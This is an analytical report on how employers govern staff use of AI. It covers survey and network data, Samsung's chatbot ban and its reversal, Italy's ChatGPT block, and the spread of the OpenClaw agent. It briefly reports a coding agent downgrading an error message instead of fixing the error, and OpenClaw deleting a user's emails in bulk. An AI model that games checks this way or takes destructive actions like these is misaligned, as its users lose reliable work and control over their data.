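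One likely reason is that workers could already use ChatGPT for free. A company chatbot gave them a safer version of something they had, whereas employers who encouraged its use let them know it was acceptable. That could matter a lot to people unsure of the rules or afraid of looking lazy. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite an experiment that offered Microsoft Copilot to randomly selected workers and found that uptake depended heavily on which firm they worked for.

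### Why the comparison does not prove cause

An employer might buy a chatbot because its staff already use AI and ask for one. Use would then be high in workplaces with a company chatbot even if the purchase changed nothing. Employers that encouraged AI were also slightly younger and more productive than others, and may differ in unmeasured ways. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore call their comparison descriptive.

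Workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use were 36.5 percentage points more likely to have ever used a chatbot. Adjusting for the firm's age, size and productivity and for each worker's tasks only reduced the gap to 34.7 points, so those factors explain little of it. But the adjustments don't account for how keen the staff were on AI before the employer acted.

Keen users may also be more likely to notice encouragement. To test this, the researchers replaced each worker's report of the employer's policy with coworkers' reports. The link between encouragement and use became about twice as strong, so selective noticing by individual workers cannot explain it. Enthusiasm shared across a workplace still could, because the coworkers would be keen users too. Giving a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of similar workplaces would separate the effect of the tool from the enthusiasm that led an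 employer to buy it.

The effect of training is also hard to interpret because courses may have different aims. Among chatbot users, those whose employer offered training without encouragement were less likely to report saving time than those whose employer did nothing. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some courses aim to prevent misuse rather than raise productivity. A course that mostly lists what not to paste into a chatbot might reduce rule-breaking without increasing use, so it would look like a failure in a survey of total use.

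### Total use and unapproved use

None of the percentages in the table measures unapproved use. The questionnaire covered the employer's policy and which chatbots people used, but not whether they followed the rules or used a personal account. A worker who uses both the company chatbot and a forbidden one would be part of the 93%.

The 41% is also a poor measure of rule-breaking, because it includes workers whose employer allowed chatbots without promoting them, workers under a ban, and workers who had no policy or did not know of one. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary for general readers, describes all of these as workplaces "without AI policies", but the first two groups had policies. Across the whole survey, 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them, and 6% reported a ban. About 13% had no policy, and about 18% did not know.

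Chatbot use in workplaces with a ban was roughly a third of the baseline rate. If the baseline is the 41% in the table, about 14% of workers under a ban had used a chatbot at work, or less than 1% of everyone surveyed. Defiance of outright bans therefore accounts for little of the AI use reported in the survey. Some of the 14% may have used a chatbot only before the ban began, but other workers may have broken a ban without reporting it.

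In the survey, workers whose employer supplied a standard chatbot seem to have added it to the products they already used, rather than replacing them. Of these workers, 30% used ChatGPT for work every week, compared with 24% of workers without a company chatbot. Weekly use of Microsoft Copilot was 28% among workers with a standard company chatbot and 10% among those without one. Between 1% and 2% of each group used Google's Gemini weekly. However, some of the 30% were probably using a company version of ChatGPT, and these figures do not adjust for differences in occupation.

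Unapproved use can also fall because employers relax their rules, even if workers behave as before. Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?* reports that in the previous round of the survey, a year earlier, 35% of workers said their employer actively restricted ChatGPT. The later question about bans was narrower, so the fall to 6% exaggerates the change, but many employers had clearly relaxed their rules. A clerk who used ChatGPT through the same personal account in both years might have broken the rules only in the first, but the supplier's data would be no safer in the second.

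### A falling share and a rising number

Netskope inspects traffic between its customers' computers and the internet. In its records, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% from October 2024 to October 2025, while the share with managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share who used both rose from 4% to 9%.

During the same period, the number of people using AI apps tripled in the average organisation. If an organisation started with 100 AI users and ended with 300, Netskope's percentages give the following numbers.

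| Accounts used | Share at the start | Share at the end | People at the start | People at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed only | 21% | 53% | 21 | 159 |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 4 | 27 |
| Personal only | 74% | 38% | 74 | 114 |
| Any personal account | 78% | 47% | 78 | 141 |

The first three rows add up to 99 people at the start because of rounding. People with a personal account became a minority of AI users, yet there were 63 more of them. In general, if the number of AI users grows by a factor *g* while the personal share goes from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the number of people on personal accounts changes by a factor of

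*g* × *s*₁ / *s*₀.

The number of people on personal accounts grew by a factor of about 1.8 (3 × 0.47 / 0.78). It would have fallen only if the number of AI users had grown by a factor of less than 1.66 (0.78 / 0.47).

The calculation assumes that the tripling and the percentages describe the same typical organisation. They may not, because an average across organisations counts small and large firms equally, while a percentage of all users gives large firms more weight. If AI use grew only 1.5-fold at the largest customers, and most users worked there, the total on personal accounts would have fallen by about 10%. The 1.8 figure is therefore an estimate for an average organisation, and the total across all of Netskope's customers could have changed by a different amount or even fallen.

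The company's European figures need less guesswork because they give AI users as a share of staff. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* reports that this share rose from 35% to 65% in a year, while the share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%. Multiplying the two shares gives about 28% of staff on personal accounts in both years. The 36-point fall came entirely from new AI users, most of whom used managed accounts.

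The makeup of the 28% did change. The share of staff who used only personal accounts fell from about 25% to 18%, while the share who used both personal and managed accounts rose from about 2% to 10%. Many Europeans may have gained a managed account and kept their personal one, but the published totals do not show how individuals' use changed.

An employer can use the share to judge whether the approved tool is becoming the normal choice. The number is a better guide to how many people might send a customer's data to an account the employer cannot oversee, though it does not measure how much they send. Prompts to AI apps rose sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month, so each user sent about twice as many as before. But Netskope does not divide the prompts by type of account, and a person with both kinds might send nearly everything through the managed one.

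Neither figure measures what would have happened without managed accounts. In the example, 159 people used only managed accounts at the end. If all of them would otherwise have used personal accounts, supplying managed ones kept all 159 off personal accounts. If most would not have used AI at all, it kept far fewer people off personal accounts and mainly created new users.

### People who keep a personal account

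In its later AI report, Netskope (2026) found that the shift from personal to managed apps stopped around March 2026 and then slightly reversed. By July, 56% of AI users used only managed apps, 14% used both, and 30% used only personal ones.

Netskope interprets this as employers choosing to limit personal apps instead of trying to move everyone off them. The people still using personal apps may also be harder to move. Some may have no managed account, and others may need a feature that the approved tool lacks. An employer would have to ask them why they still use personal apps.

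People with both kinds of account are the most informative group because they have an approved tool and use it. Netskope interprets the group's growth as a sign that employers' tools still lack the convenience or features people want. That may be right, but the group could also include people who received a managed account halfway through the period, or who used a personal chatbot at lunch to plan a holiday.

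These figures do not support the common claim that supplying approved tools cuts unapproved use by about 90%. The personal share in the 2025 records fell by 40%, from 78% to 47%. A 90% cut would have taken it to about 8%. Because the number of users tripled, the share would have had to fall below 3% to cut the number of people by 90%. The Danish survey did not measure unapproved use, so it cannot support the claim either. An individual employer might still do much better than the average, since Netskope's figures combine organisations that supplied a tool with others that did not.

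One statistic in the records does come close to 90%. Among AI users, 62% used a managed account and 9% used both a managed and a personal one, so about 85% of managed-account users used only the managed account. But many of them may never have had a personal account. The calculation also leaves out people who were given a managed account and ignored it, because they count as users of personal apps only. By July 2026, the share had fallen to 80%.

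Surveys suggest that more people use both employer-supplied and public AI tools than the network records show. The Melbourne survey's figures imply that at least 29% of AI users with tools from their employer also used free public ones, compared with about 15% in Netskope's 2025 records. The survey covered other workplaces and could include use on phones, so the gap doesn't measure how much the records miss, but one would expect a higher survey figure if the records miss some use.

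An employer that rolls out accounts gradually could measure their effect on personal use by choosing at random which teams get them first and comparing those teams with the ones still waiting. It would also need an anonymous survey, because if employees switched to their phones, the network records would show a drop in personal use that hadn't happened.

### Do blocks on named apps hold?

According to Netskope, 90% of organisations block some AI apps while supplying others. The average organisation "actively" blocks 10 apps, meaning that someone there has tried to use each one and been stopped. The most commonly blocked were ZeroGPT, which checks whether AI wrote a text, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

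Netskope concludes that blocking AI apps has generally been very effective. The number of AI apps it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the number in use at an average organisation rose only from 6 to 8. In the 1% of organisations that used the most apps, which Netskope describes as having laxer controls, the number rose from 47 to 89.

The growth in tracked apps is weak evidence that blocks work. Most people need only a few chatbots, so the catalogue could grow to 10,000 apps without employees at a particular firm wanting more than eight. The organisations with 89 apps may have looser rules, but they may also be larger or employ more programmers. Stronger evidence would come from comparing visits to an app before and after a block, and checking whether the same people moved to another app.

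The count of apps is also uncertain. Netskope's *An AI Reality Check* (2026) reports that staff at the average enterprise use 60 AI apps each week, up from 35 a year earlier. This count presumably uses a broader definition of an AI app, since 60 a week is incompatible with a total of 8. Under the broader definition, the number of apps rose by about 70% in a year, which makes the blocks look less effective at limiting the variety of apps.

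Still, a block on a named app plausibly does usually work on the computers and networks it covers, because getting round it takes some effort and a permitted app is often good enough. It does not stop employees from using personal accounts on apps the employer allows. That requires a control that can distinguish personal logins from work ones, and only 28% of organisations had real-time controls on personal ChatGPT accounts. The records also do not show what blocked employees went on to do on their phones.

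### What the records leave out

Netskope sells the inspection and blocking tools that its reports recommend, so it benefits both when personal accounts look alarming and when blocks look effective. The fall in the personal share is somewhat more credible because it makes the problem look smaller. However, the company's March post describes the 12% of enterprise users who use personal AI apps each week as "bypassing approved tools." Some of them may have no approved tool to bypass, and others may have permission to use personal apps.

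The customers pay to inspect their traffic, so they probably care more about security than most employers and may supply managed accounts sooner. Personal use could therefore be higher elsewhere, especially at small firms.

The reports also use measures that cannot be joined into one series. For 2025, Netskope reported that 15% of people in the average organisation used AI apps each month. It reported 44% each week in its March post and 59% each week, for the median organisation, in its July report. Growth alone cannot explain the difference, because the March post also put weekly use a year earlier at 19%, already above the monthly figure for the end of 2025. Netskope must have changed the apps or the customers it counted, so comparing its figures for personal accounts, 47% in 2025 and 44% in July 2026, is risky.

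Recorded breaches of data rules have a similar weakness. The average organisation saw 223 a month in the 2025 figures, twice as many as a year earlier. Prompts rose sixfold, so the rate per prompt fell by about two-thirds. But half of organisations had no enforceable data rules for AI apps, and a breach is recorded only where a rule exists. The lower rate might still mean that managed accounts and training made people more careful, but Netskope thinks the true increase in breaches was larger than the recorded one.

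Coding agents are harder still to classify. *Beyond Shadow AI* (Canzanese, 2026) reports that 75% of organisations now use Claude Code and 58% use OpenAI's Codex, a similar product, compared with almost none a year earlier. These figures include any organisation whose staff use the product, whether or not the employer approved it. Netskope also found that the number of people using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to data and tools, rose 250% in 10 weeks. That count covers only connections to servers on the internet, so it would not include an agent that uses the protocol to reach files on the laptop it runs on.

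## When AI is banned: Samsung in 2023 and Italy's block of ChatGPT

Network records do not show what employees do on their own phones after a block, but two restrictions from 2023 give some idea of what a ban can achieve. Samsung banned chatbots after engineers uploaded confidential code, then brought the same kind of product back three years later. There seem to be no public figures on how many staff obeyed during those three years. In Italy, a regulator's order made ChatGPT unavailable for about a month. Searches for ways around the block jumped immediately, but programmers' overall output hardly changed.

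### What Samsung's engineers uploaded

In spring 2023, Samsung Electronics' chip division lifted an earlier ban on ChatGPT. Staff leaked company information three times within the next 20 days, according to Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident*. According to CIO Dive, one employee pasted in faulty source code from a database program to find a fix, another submitted code for identifying defective equipment and asked for a better version, and a third turned a recording of a meeting into text and asked for minutes.

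All three employees had permission to use ChatGPT but put the wrong data into it. The leaks are a reason Samsung might want a ban, but they aren't evidence that bans fail, because the employees weren't evading one.

The division first responded by limiting each prompt to 1,024 bytes, or roughly 170 English words. That would stop someone from pasting in a long transcript, but not a few lines of secret code. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that the division also told staff not to use generative AI for work.

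### A temporary ban that lasted three years

Samsung then extended the restriction to its Device eXperience (DX) division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances. From May 1, 2023, DX staff could not use chatbots on company computers, tablets or phones. They could still use chatbots on their own devices, but could not enter anything about the company. Samsung threatened to dismiss people who broke the rules (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). The threat was a weaker deterrent on personal phones, where the company had little chance of noticing a breach.

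Many staff may have accepted the reason for the ban. In a survey of the DX division that April, 65% of respondents said using ChatGPT for work could create security risks. But people sometimes take risks they recognize, and the published result does not show how many respondents intended to stop using it.

Samsung told staff that the ban would last only until it had prepared a secure way to use generative AI, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. It promised a tool for translating, summarising and writing code. The result was Gauss, an in-house model that Samsung encouraged staff to use while it restricted outside services.

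Samsung's DX division began allowing outside chatbots again on June 12, 2026. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) reports that staff may now choose between ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude, and that Samsung is keeping Gauss because it connects to the company's internal systems. Samsung first tested candidate services with about 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. Nine days after the launch, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access to both products for all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea and all DX staff worldwide.

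Song's (2026) *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'* reports that the chip division, where the leaks had happened, was already using Claude by then. By August, one of Samsung's chip businesses was using Claude Code. TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design* reports that the tool saved time but also made serious mistakes, such as downgrading an error message instead of fixing the error.

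Samsung's 2026 rules depend on the account as well as the tool. Han (2026) explains in *SamsungElectronics Completes Rollout of 'OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Enterprise Versions'* that staff get enterprise versions that let the company protect data and manage access. Samsung's announcements do not permit staff to put company data into personal accounts. In June, Samsung was still writing detailed policies for different jobs.

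Samsung had reasons to reverse the ban even if it had worked. It could now buy managed versions of the products, and its chairman had called for the whole company to adopt AI faster. The reversal suggests that Gauss alone was not enough, since Samsung said it wanted staff to have the tools best suited to their work. Neither the company's statements nor the news reports show whether staff used ChatGPT on their phones during the ban.

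### Other employers that restricted chatbots

Fortune (2023) reported that JPMorgan and Bank of America, like Samsung, had banned ChatGPT. Goldman Sachs restricted it too, but Jo notes that the bank's developers still used other generative AI tools to write and test code. A "ban" in a headline can therefore mean anything from blocking one website to prohibiting generative AI altogether.

SK hynix, another large South Korean chipmaker, had prohibited AI services by May 2023. By June 2026, it was running internal services built on open-source models while still restricting outside AI agents, according to Song. Its chief executive, Kwak No-jeong, said the company was considering Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise. It planned to start with work unrelated to "national core technologies", the industrial secrets that South Korea protects most closely.

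### Italian programmers during the block

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Access returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the block to study how programmers work without ChatGPT. They followed more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the four working days from March 27 to 30 with the four from April 3 to 6.

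Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. If *I*₀ and *I*₁ are Italian activity before and after the block, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are activity in the comparison countries, the estimated effect is

(*I*₁ − *I*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀).

For example, if the share of active users rose from 23% to 24% in Italy and from 23% to 25% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the block would be −1 percentage point, even though Italian activity went up. The subtraction removes the effect of events that affect all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. The researchers also ran the same comparison for the week before Easter in 2022, when there was no block, and found no similar pattern.

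On a typical day, about 23% of the users recorded productive activity. The block changed that share by an estimated +0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The margin of error is about −0.9 to +2.1 points, so a large fall in the number of active programmers is unlikely, at least in the first week.

Less experienced users (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, but the effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. The evidence for this was stronger, because the rise in activity mostly lost statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Experienced users resolved slightly fewer of the problems logged in their projects, but that evidence was borderline too.

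This may be because ChatGPT's code was often wrong in 2023 and beginners struggled to spot the mistakes. Coding tools are much better now, so a block today would probably hurt programmers' work more.

The study's first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much more dramatic figure, a fall of about 50% in Italian developers' output for two working days. That figure covered only software releases by users who listed an organisation on their profile. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, and the block reduced that share by 1.2 percentage points. The other measures of output showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50% figure is not good evidence that a ban halves programmers' work.

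### The rush to get around the block

Italians started looking for ways past the block almost immediately. On the first working day, Google searches about a common type of tool for bypassing blocks were 52 points higher than expected from trends in other EU countries. The average rise over the week was 21 points. These points are on Google's relative scale of search interest, so they do not mean that 52% of Italians looked for such a tool.

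People who search for a tool to get around a block may not go on to use one, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted users of a free anonymity network. Connections of a kind that is harder to block rose by 9% to 10% over the week, while ordinary connections barely changed. This increase was much smaller than the jump in searches, but the network is only one of the tools people could have used.

Searches fell back over the following three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed or had given up. The data don't link the searches to the programmers on GitHub, so nobody can tell how many of the 36,000 evaded the block. Their output may have stayed stable because many got around the block, because they had never relied on ChatGPT, or because they switched to another tool, such as GitHub's own coding assistant, Copilot, which still worked in Italy.

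### What a national block can tell an employer

The Italian block has a big advantage over the Melbourne survey's comparison of employers with and without bans, because Italy's regulator acted for reasons unrelated to programmers' behavior and the block reached everyone on the same day. The rise in searches is therefore good evidence that a sudden block makes some people look for a way around it.

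Evasion of Italy's block is poor evidence of how many employees would defy their employer. The regulator was investigating OpenAI, not its users, whereas Samsung's staff risked their jobs. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid tools that bypass blocks on work devices, so much of the evasion may have taken place at home.

An employer's ban is also easier to get around than a national one. A Samsung employee could reach ChatGPT on a personal phone, while someone in Italy who switched from a laptop to a phone on a local network still met the block. But an employer's ban is riskier to break, and the Italian study cannot show which difference matters more.

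The study counted coding activity on public GitHub projects, which include hobbyists' work as well as companies'. It did not measure whether people sent confidential files to a chatbot, which is what an employer most needs to know. If output stayed the same after a ban, the ban might still have prevented leaks, or everyone might have ignored it.

### A model in which bans cannot work

Canale and Soulis argue that prohibition alone does not solve the problem. They cite a model in which it leaves risk close to the starting level. The model, from Bello and Hastings's *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026), covers staff who use personal AI accounts for work. It ranks employers on five levels by how many of seven types of technical control they use. These include filters that block websites, software that detects confidential data on its way out, and limits on who can open which files.

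One of its main results is a "gap", the share of the protection in standard AI risk frameworks that an employer cannot enforce on personal accounts. Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of the frameworks' coverage is enforceable without technical controls, which gives a starting gap of 0.77. They also assume that all seven controls together close 90% of it. With *n* controls in place, the gap is

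0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × *n*/7).

| Level | Technical controls in use | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimized | 7 | 0.08 |

The conclusion about bans follows from the definitions. Prohibition means a written ban with no technical controls, and the starting level also assumes no technical controls, so the level under prohibition equals the starting level. The formula has no term for how many employees obey, so it would give 0.77 whether every employee stopped using AI or none did.

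Bello and Hastings acknowledge that their model is directional rather than empirical, and that its structure guarantees its trends. When they varied the one-quarter assumption from 0.15 to 0.40, the starting gap moved between 0.86 and 0.63, but the formula ensured that more controls always meant a smaller gap. The model is a reasonable way to express the view that a rule needs enforcement, but it provides no evidence on whether staff follow bans. It is also of little use for understanding a ban that the employer enforces with a website filter, because the filter is already one of the seven controls.

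A model that could test a ban would have to include behaviour. Suppose that a share *h* of the people using AI stop when the ban begins, and that each person who carries on becomes *m* times as risky, perhaps because they move to an account that nobody can check. The risk after the ban, as a multiple of the risk before, is

(1 − *h*) × *m*.

If half of the users stop, a ban reduces risk unless the rest become more than twice as risky. In the Danish survey, chatbot use under a ban was about a third of the baseline rate. If the bans caused that whole difference, the remaining users would have to become three times as risky to cancel the benefit. The bans probably caused only part of it, since employers with little interest in AI may be more likely to ban it. Nobody has measured how much riskier the remaining users become. Still, people who make the common claim that bans achieve nothing haven't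 shown that almost no users stop or that the rest become much riskier.

### The case for a ban

The best reason for a ban is that nobody can take back an upload. A company that delays using AI gets somewhat less work done, but it cannot recover a chip design once the wrong people have it. In a 2026 US case that Bello and Hastings describe, a defendant typed legal strategy into a consumer AI assistant, and the court ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the material. Entering the text caused the harm, so checking the assistant's answer afterwards would not have helped.

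A ban also gives a company time to prepare. In May 2023, Samsung had evidence of leaks and no tool of its own to offer, so a quick ban was defensible. But three years is a long time for staff to wait. If a company calls a ban temporary without setting an end date, people with urgent work have little reason to keep complying.

A ban is also easy to understand, which helps employees who want to follow the rules. "Do not enter customer records" takes a second to read and requires no judgement about which products are safe. But a ban does nothing for employees who know the rule and have a deadline. They still need the tool, as Bello and Hastings say of Samsung's engineers.

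### When a ban is likely to hold

Employees are more likely to follow a ban on putting particular data into AI tools than a ban on AI itself. The narrower ban forbids less, so fewer people need to break it to finish their work, and managers can explain why each kind of data is covered. SK hynix's plan follows this logic by first opening everything except its most sensitive technology to AI.

Staff also need a permitted way to do the same work, preferably from the first day of a ban. Samsung's engineers wanted to fix code and write up a meeting. An internal model that did both adequately would have removed most of their reason to use ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT was better.

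Employees can get around blocked websites if they can move the data to their own devices. In 2026, an employee of CB Financial Services, a US community bank, used a personal device and account to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank responded by blocking unapproved AI sites and tightening access to data. Only the second measure addresses uploads from a personal device. A ban depends much less on employees' obedience if few of them can open the records and nobody can easily copy them.

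Enforcement has to be likely and apply to everyone, including directors. A rule protecting a short list of secrets is easier to enforce than one covering all AI use, because an investigator can trace who opened a particular file but has no record of every question employees type into their phones.

A ban on all AI for the clerk who answers suppliers' complaints would meet almost none of these conditions. Most of the letters contain nothing secret, the clerk has a chatbot on their phone, and retyping a paragraph into it leaves no trace. Prohibiting the clerk from entering bank details into outside chatbots, while providing an approved assistant for the letters, would restrict the clerk much less and protect the data that matters most.

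## Agents that staff brought in themselves: OpenClaw and Amazon's coding tools

In early 2026, employees began connecting a free agent called OpenClaw to their work accounts. Unlike a chatbot, it could send messages and change files while they were away from the keyboard. Several employers banned it before they had anything similar to offer. At Amazon, engineers openly asked for a rival to the company's own coding agent and got it about three months later. There seems to be no public count of how many people broke a rule in either case.

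### From a hobby project to office laptops

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built the agent OpenClaw, which he first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. It's open source, so anyone can copy and change the code. The agent runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack, and uses an outside company's language model to decide what to do. It can run commands, control a web browser, and read and write files.

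The first version of OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot, came out in November 2025, according to National Technology News' *Amazon employees giving AI 'unnecessary tasks' to inflate token use*. It became widely known only in late January 2026. On January 29, *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks* (Tarre, 2026) reported that employees at 22% of Token Security's customer organisations were actively using it. Token Security sells software that finds AI agents and limits their access.

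This is the only published share of organisations, and it is easy to misread. In Balilti (2026), in *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*, the company explains that it reached the figure in less than a week, but not how many customers it has. The 22% is also a share of organisations with at least one user. If each of an organisation's *n* employees has the same independent chance *q* of using the agent, the chance that the organisation has at least one user is

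1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If users were spread at random across organisations with 500 employees each, one user in every 2,000 employees would be enough to produce the 22% result. With 100 employees each, it would take about one in 400. Colleagues copy each other, so users were probably more clustered than this and the true share may have been higher, but the result is still compatible with very few employees using OpenClaw.

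Other counts from that winter lack a total to compare them with. The security company Bitdefender saw employees installing "hundreds" of agents in its records from business computers, but its *Technical Advisory* doesn't give the number of computers checked. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 copies that anyone could reach over the internet on January 31. Many of these may have belonged to hobbyists, and the count leaves out copies whose owners followed the instructions and kept them private.

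No later survey seems to have updated the 22%. Token Security's page now carries an October 2026 date, but the figure is still January's.

### Quick bans and slow replacements

In February, an unnamed Meta executive told Wired about warning a team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs, as Hills recounts in *Meta and Other Tech Firms Restrict OpenClaw Use Amid Mounting Security Fears*. Other accounts, including an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), reported this as a company-wide ban. Meta may have had such a ban, but one executive's warning to one team does not show that it did.

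grith's *OpenClaw Got Banned. Here Is Why That Should Worry You*, a blog post from a company that sells security for coding agents, lists more cases. The South Korean companies Kakao, Naver and Karrot Market restricted the agent on their networks. A company called Valere banned it within hours of an employee sharing it on Slack. Another, Dubrink, bought a separate machine for it with no connection to company systems.

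The employers had good reasons to act quickly. TechRepublic's *OpenClaw, the Fastest-Adopted Software Ever, Is Also a Security Blind Spot* reports that Microsoft advised treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and running it only in full isolation. Bitdefender found almost 900 malicious add-ons in the agent's public directory, nearly 20% of the total. The agent could also do damage without an attacker. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* mentions that the agent began deleting emails in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta.

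China restricted OpenClaw at the height of its popularity there. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 1,000 people queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in March so that engineers could install it on their laptops. Local governments were offering grants to startups that built on it. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that, in the same month, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received warnings against installing it on office computers. Some of the restrictions extended to personal phones, according to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* says that a ministry's vulnerability database published guidelines and the central bank issued its own warning.

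Several of these organisations also had to report any copies they had already installed, for checks and possible removal. This could give an employer a list of installed copies that no network log would provide, but only if staff expect a check rather than a punishment. The news reports do not include how many came forward.

Approved versions took longer. Chinese cloud providers had their own by mid-March, and Amazon had an in-house equivalent called MeshClaw by May. On September 29, ten months after OpenClaw first appeared, Lin (2026) announced an official version for organisations in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, with central controls over what the agents can do. OpenAI, which had hired Steinberger, started the project and later donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation. The official version was ready only for pilots. Red Hat and OpenAI were testing it internally, and a finished release was due by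 the end of the year.

Lin writes that IT departments in most organisations ban such agents by default and that deployment remains limited. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), published two weeks later, predicts that employees will connect personal agents to work systems and "there's no stopping that". Neither gives figures, and each promotes a way of managing agents. By October, employees clearly had more agents to choose from. Meta's Muse, xAI's GrokBot and OpenAI's Dots had joined OpenClaw, so a ban on one named product covered a smaller share of the available agents than it had in February. Dots came closest to an approved workplace agent, since OpenAI was working with Microsoft to deploy it under Microsoft's management system.

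### What made OpenClaw attractive

None of the counts included a survey of users, so their motives have to be inferred from the product. OpenClaw worked inside the chat apps people already had open. It remembered earlier sessions, could message its user without being prompted, and could carry out a task across email, calendar, files and browser. Many approved assistants could do only part of this, and some of the Australian employers in Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' interviews had switched off agent features. Workers who wanted the whole task done often had no approved equivalent.

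Installing the agent was also easy for anyone comfortable with a command line, and much faster than an approval step that takes three weeks. Bitdefender attributes much of the agent's popularity to its one-line installation, after which users often granted it access to the whole disk.

However, low friction can't be the whole explanation. The people queuing outside Tencent's headquarters evidently found installation hard enough to need an engineer, and they spent part of an afternoon waiting for one. Unlike people waiting for an approval, they could see the queue moving and expected to leave with a working tool. The crowd also included students and retirees, so much of the demand had nothing to do with work.

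Staff probably also installed OpenClaw partly because it was fashionable. Ullrich (2026), in *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*, judged its features similar to those of other agent frameworks and thought it had gone viral mainly because of its security failures. Those failures may explain why security specialists were talking about OpenClaw, but they are a less convincing explanation for why an office worker would install it.

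### Credentials, actions and time

An agent receives company data, as a chatbot does, and can also use its user's access to the company's systems. A commercial partner's article in The Hacker News calls this the difference between a destination for data and an actor.

The clerk who answers suppliers' complaints could set up OpenClaw on a home computer without touching the work laptop. The agent requests access to the company's Slack, and the clerk clicks "Allow". If the company lets staff approve outside apps, nobody else has to agree. Slack then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent uses to access Slack from then on.

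In a scenario from Balilti, an employee with this arrangement asks the agent on WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue. The agent searches the company's Slack, reads confidential documents and sends back a summary. The question and answer travel between a phone, a home computer and two outside services, so a block on the office network doesn't stop them.

An administrator can still stop staff from approving outside apps, or look through the list of approved apps and cancel the agent's token. Passwords are harder to control because some agents sign in through a browser with the employee's saved password, which looks like the employee logging in when the company's systems record it. OpenClaw also kept its credentials in unencrypted files, which any other program running under the same user account could read.

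Agents increasingly take actions, such as editing a file, as well as look up information. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 tools that developers had built for agents. Tools that take actions rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

The partner's article warns that an agent may also keep running six months after the person who built it has left the company. It quotes Token Security data in which 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" had never been used, although their credentials still worked. These probably included agents built on approved platforms, so the figure is better evidence of neglect than of rule-breaking.

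An employer that finds an agent can cut off its access and prevent further harm, whereas nobody can take back an uploaded file. Deleting the program is not enough, because anyone who has copied one of its tokens can keep using that token until an administrator cancels it. Finding the agent is harder, especially on a computer the company doesn't own.

### How Amazon's engineers asked for a rival tool

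Amazon released its own coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. In October, after an assessment of about six months, it labelled OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use". Claude Code briefly had the same label, until a reporter asked about it. In a November memo, two senior executives made Kiro the company's recommended tool. Amazon would keep supporting the tools engineers already used but did not plan to support more from other companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025).

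Amazon had a commercial reason for the policy. It sells Kiro, and the memo asked engineers for feedback to improve it. But Amazon had also invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, and Kiro relied largely on Anthropic's technology.

By February 2026, Amazon engineers were openly objecting to limits on Claude Code. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) reports that they needed approval to use it on production code (the code that runs live services), and that about 1,500 employees backed its formal adoption in an internal discussion thread. Some engineers had to promote Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. One employee warned that customers would ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own staff, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

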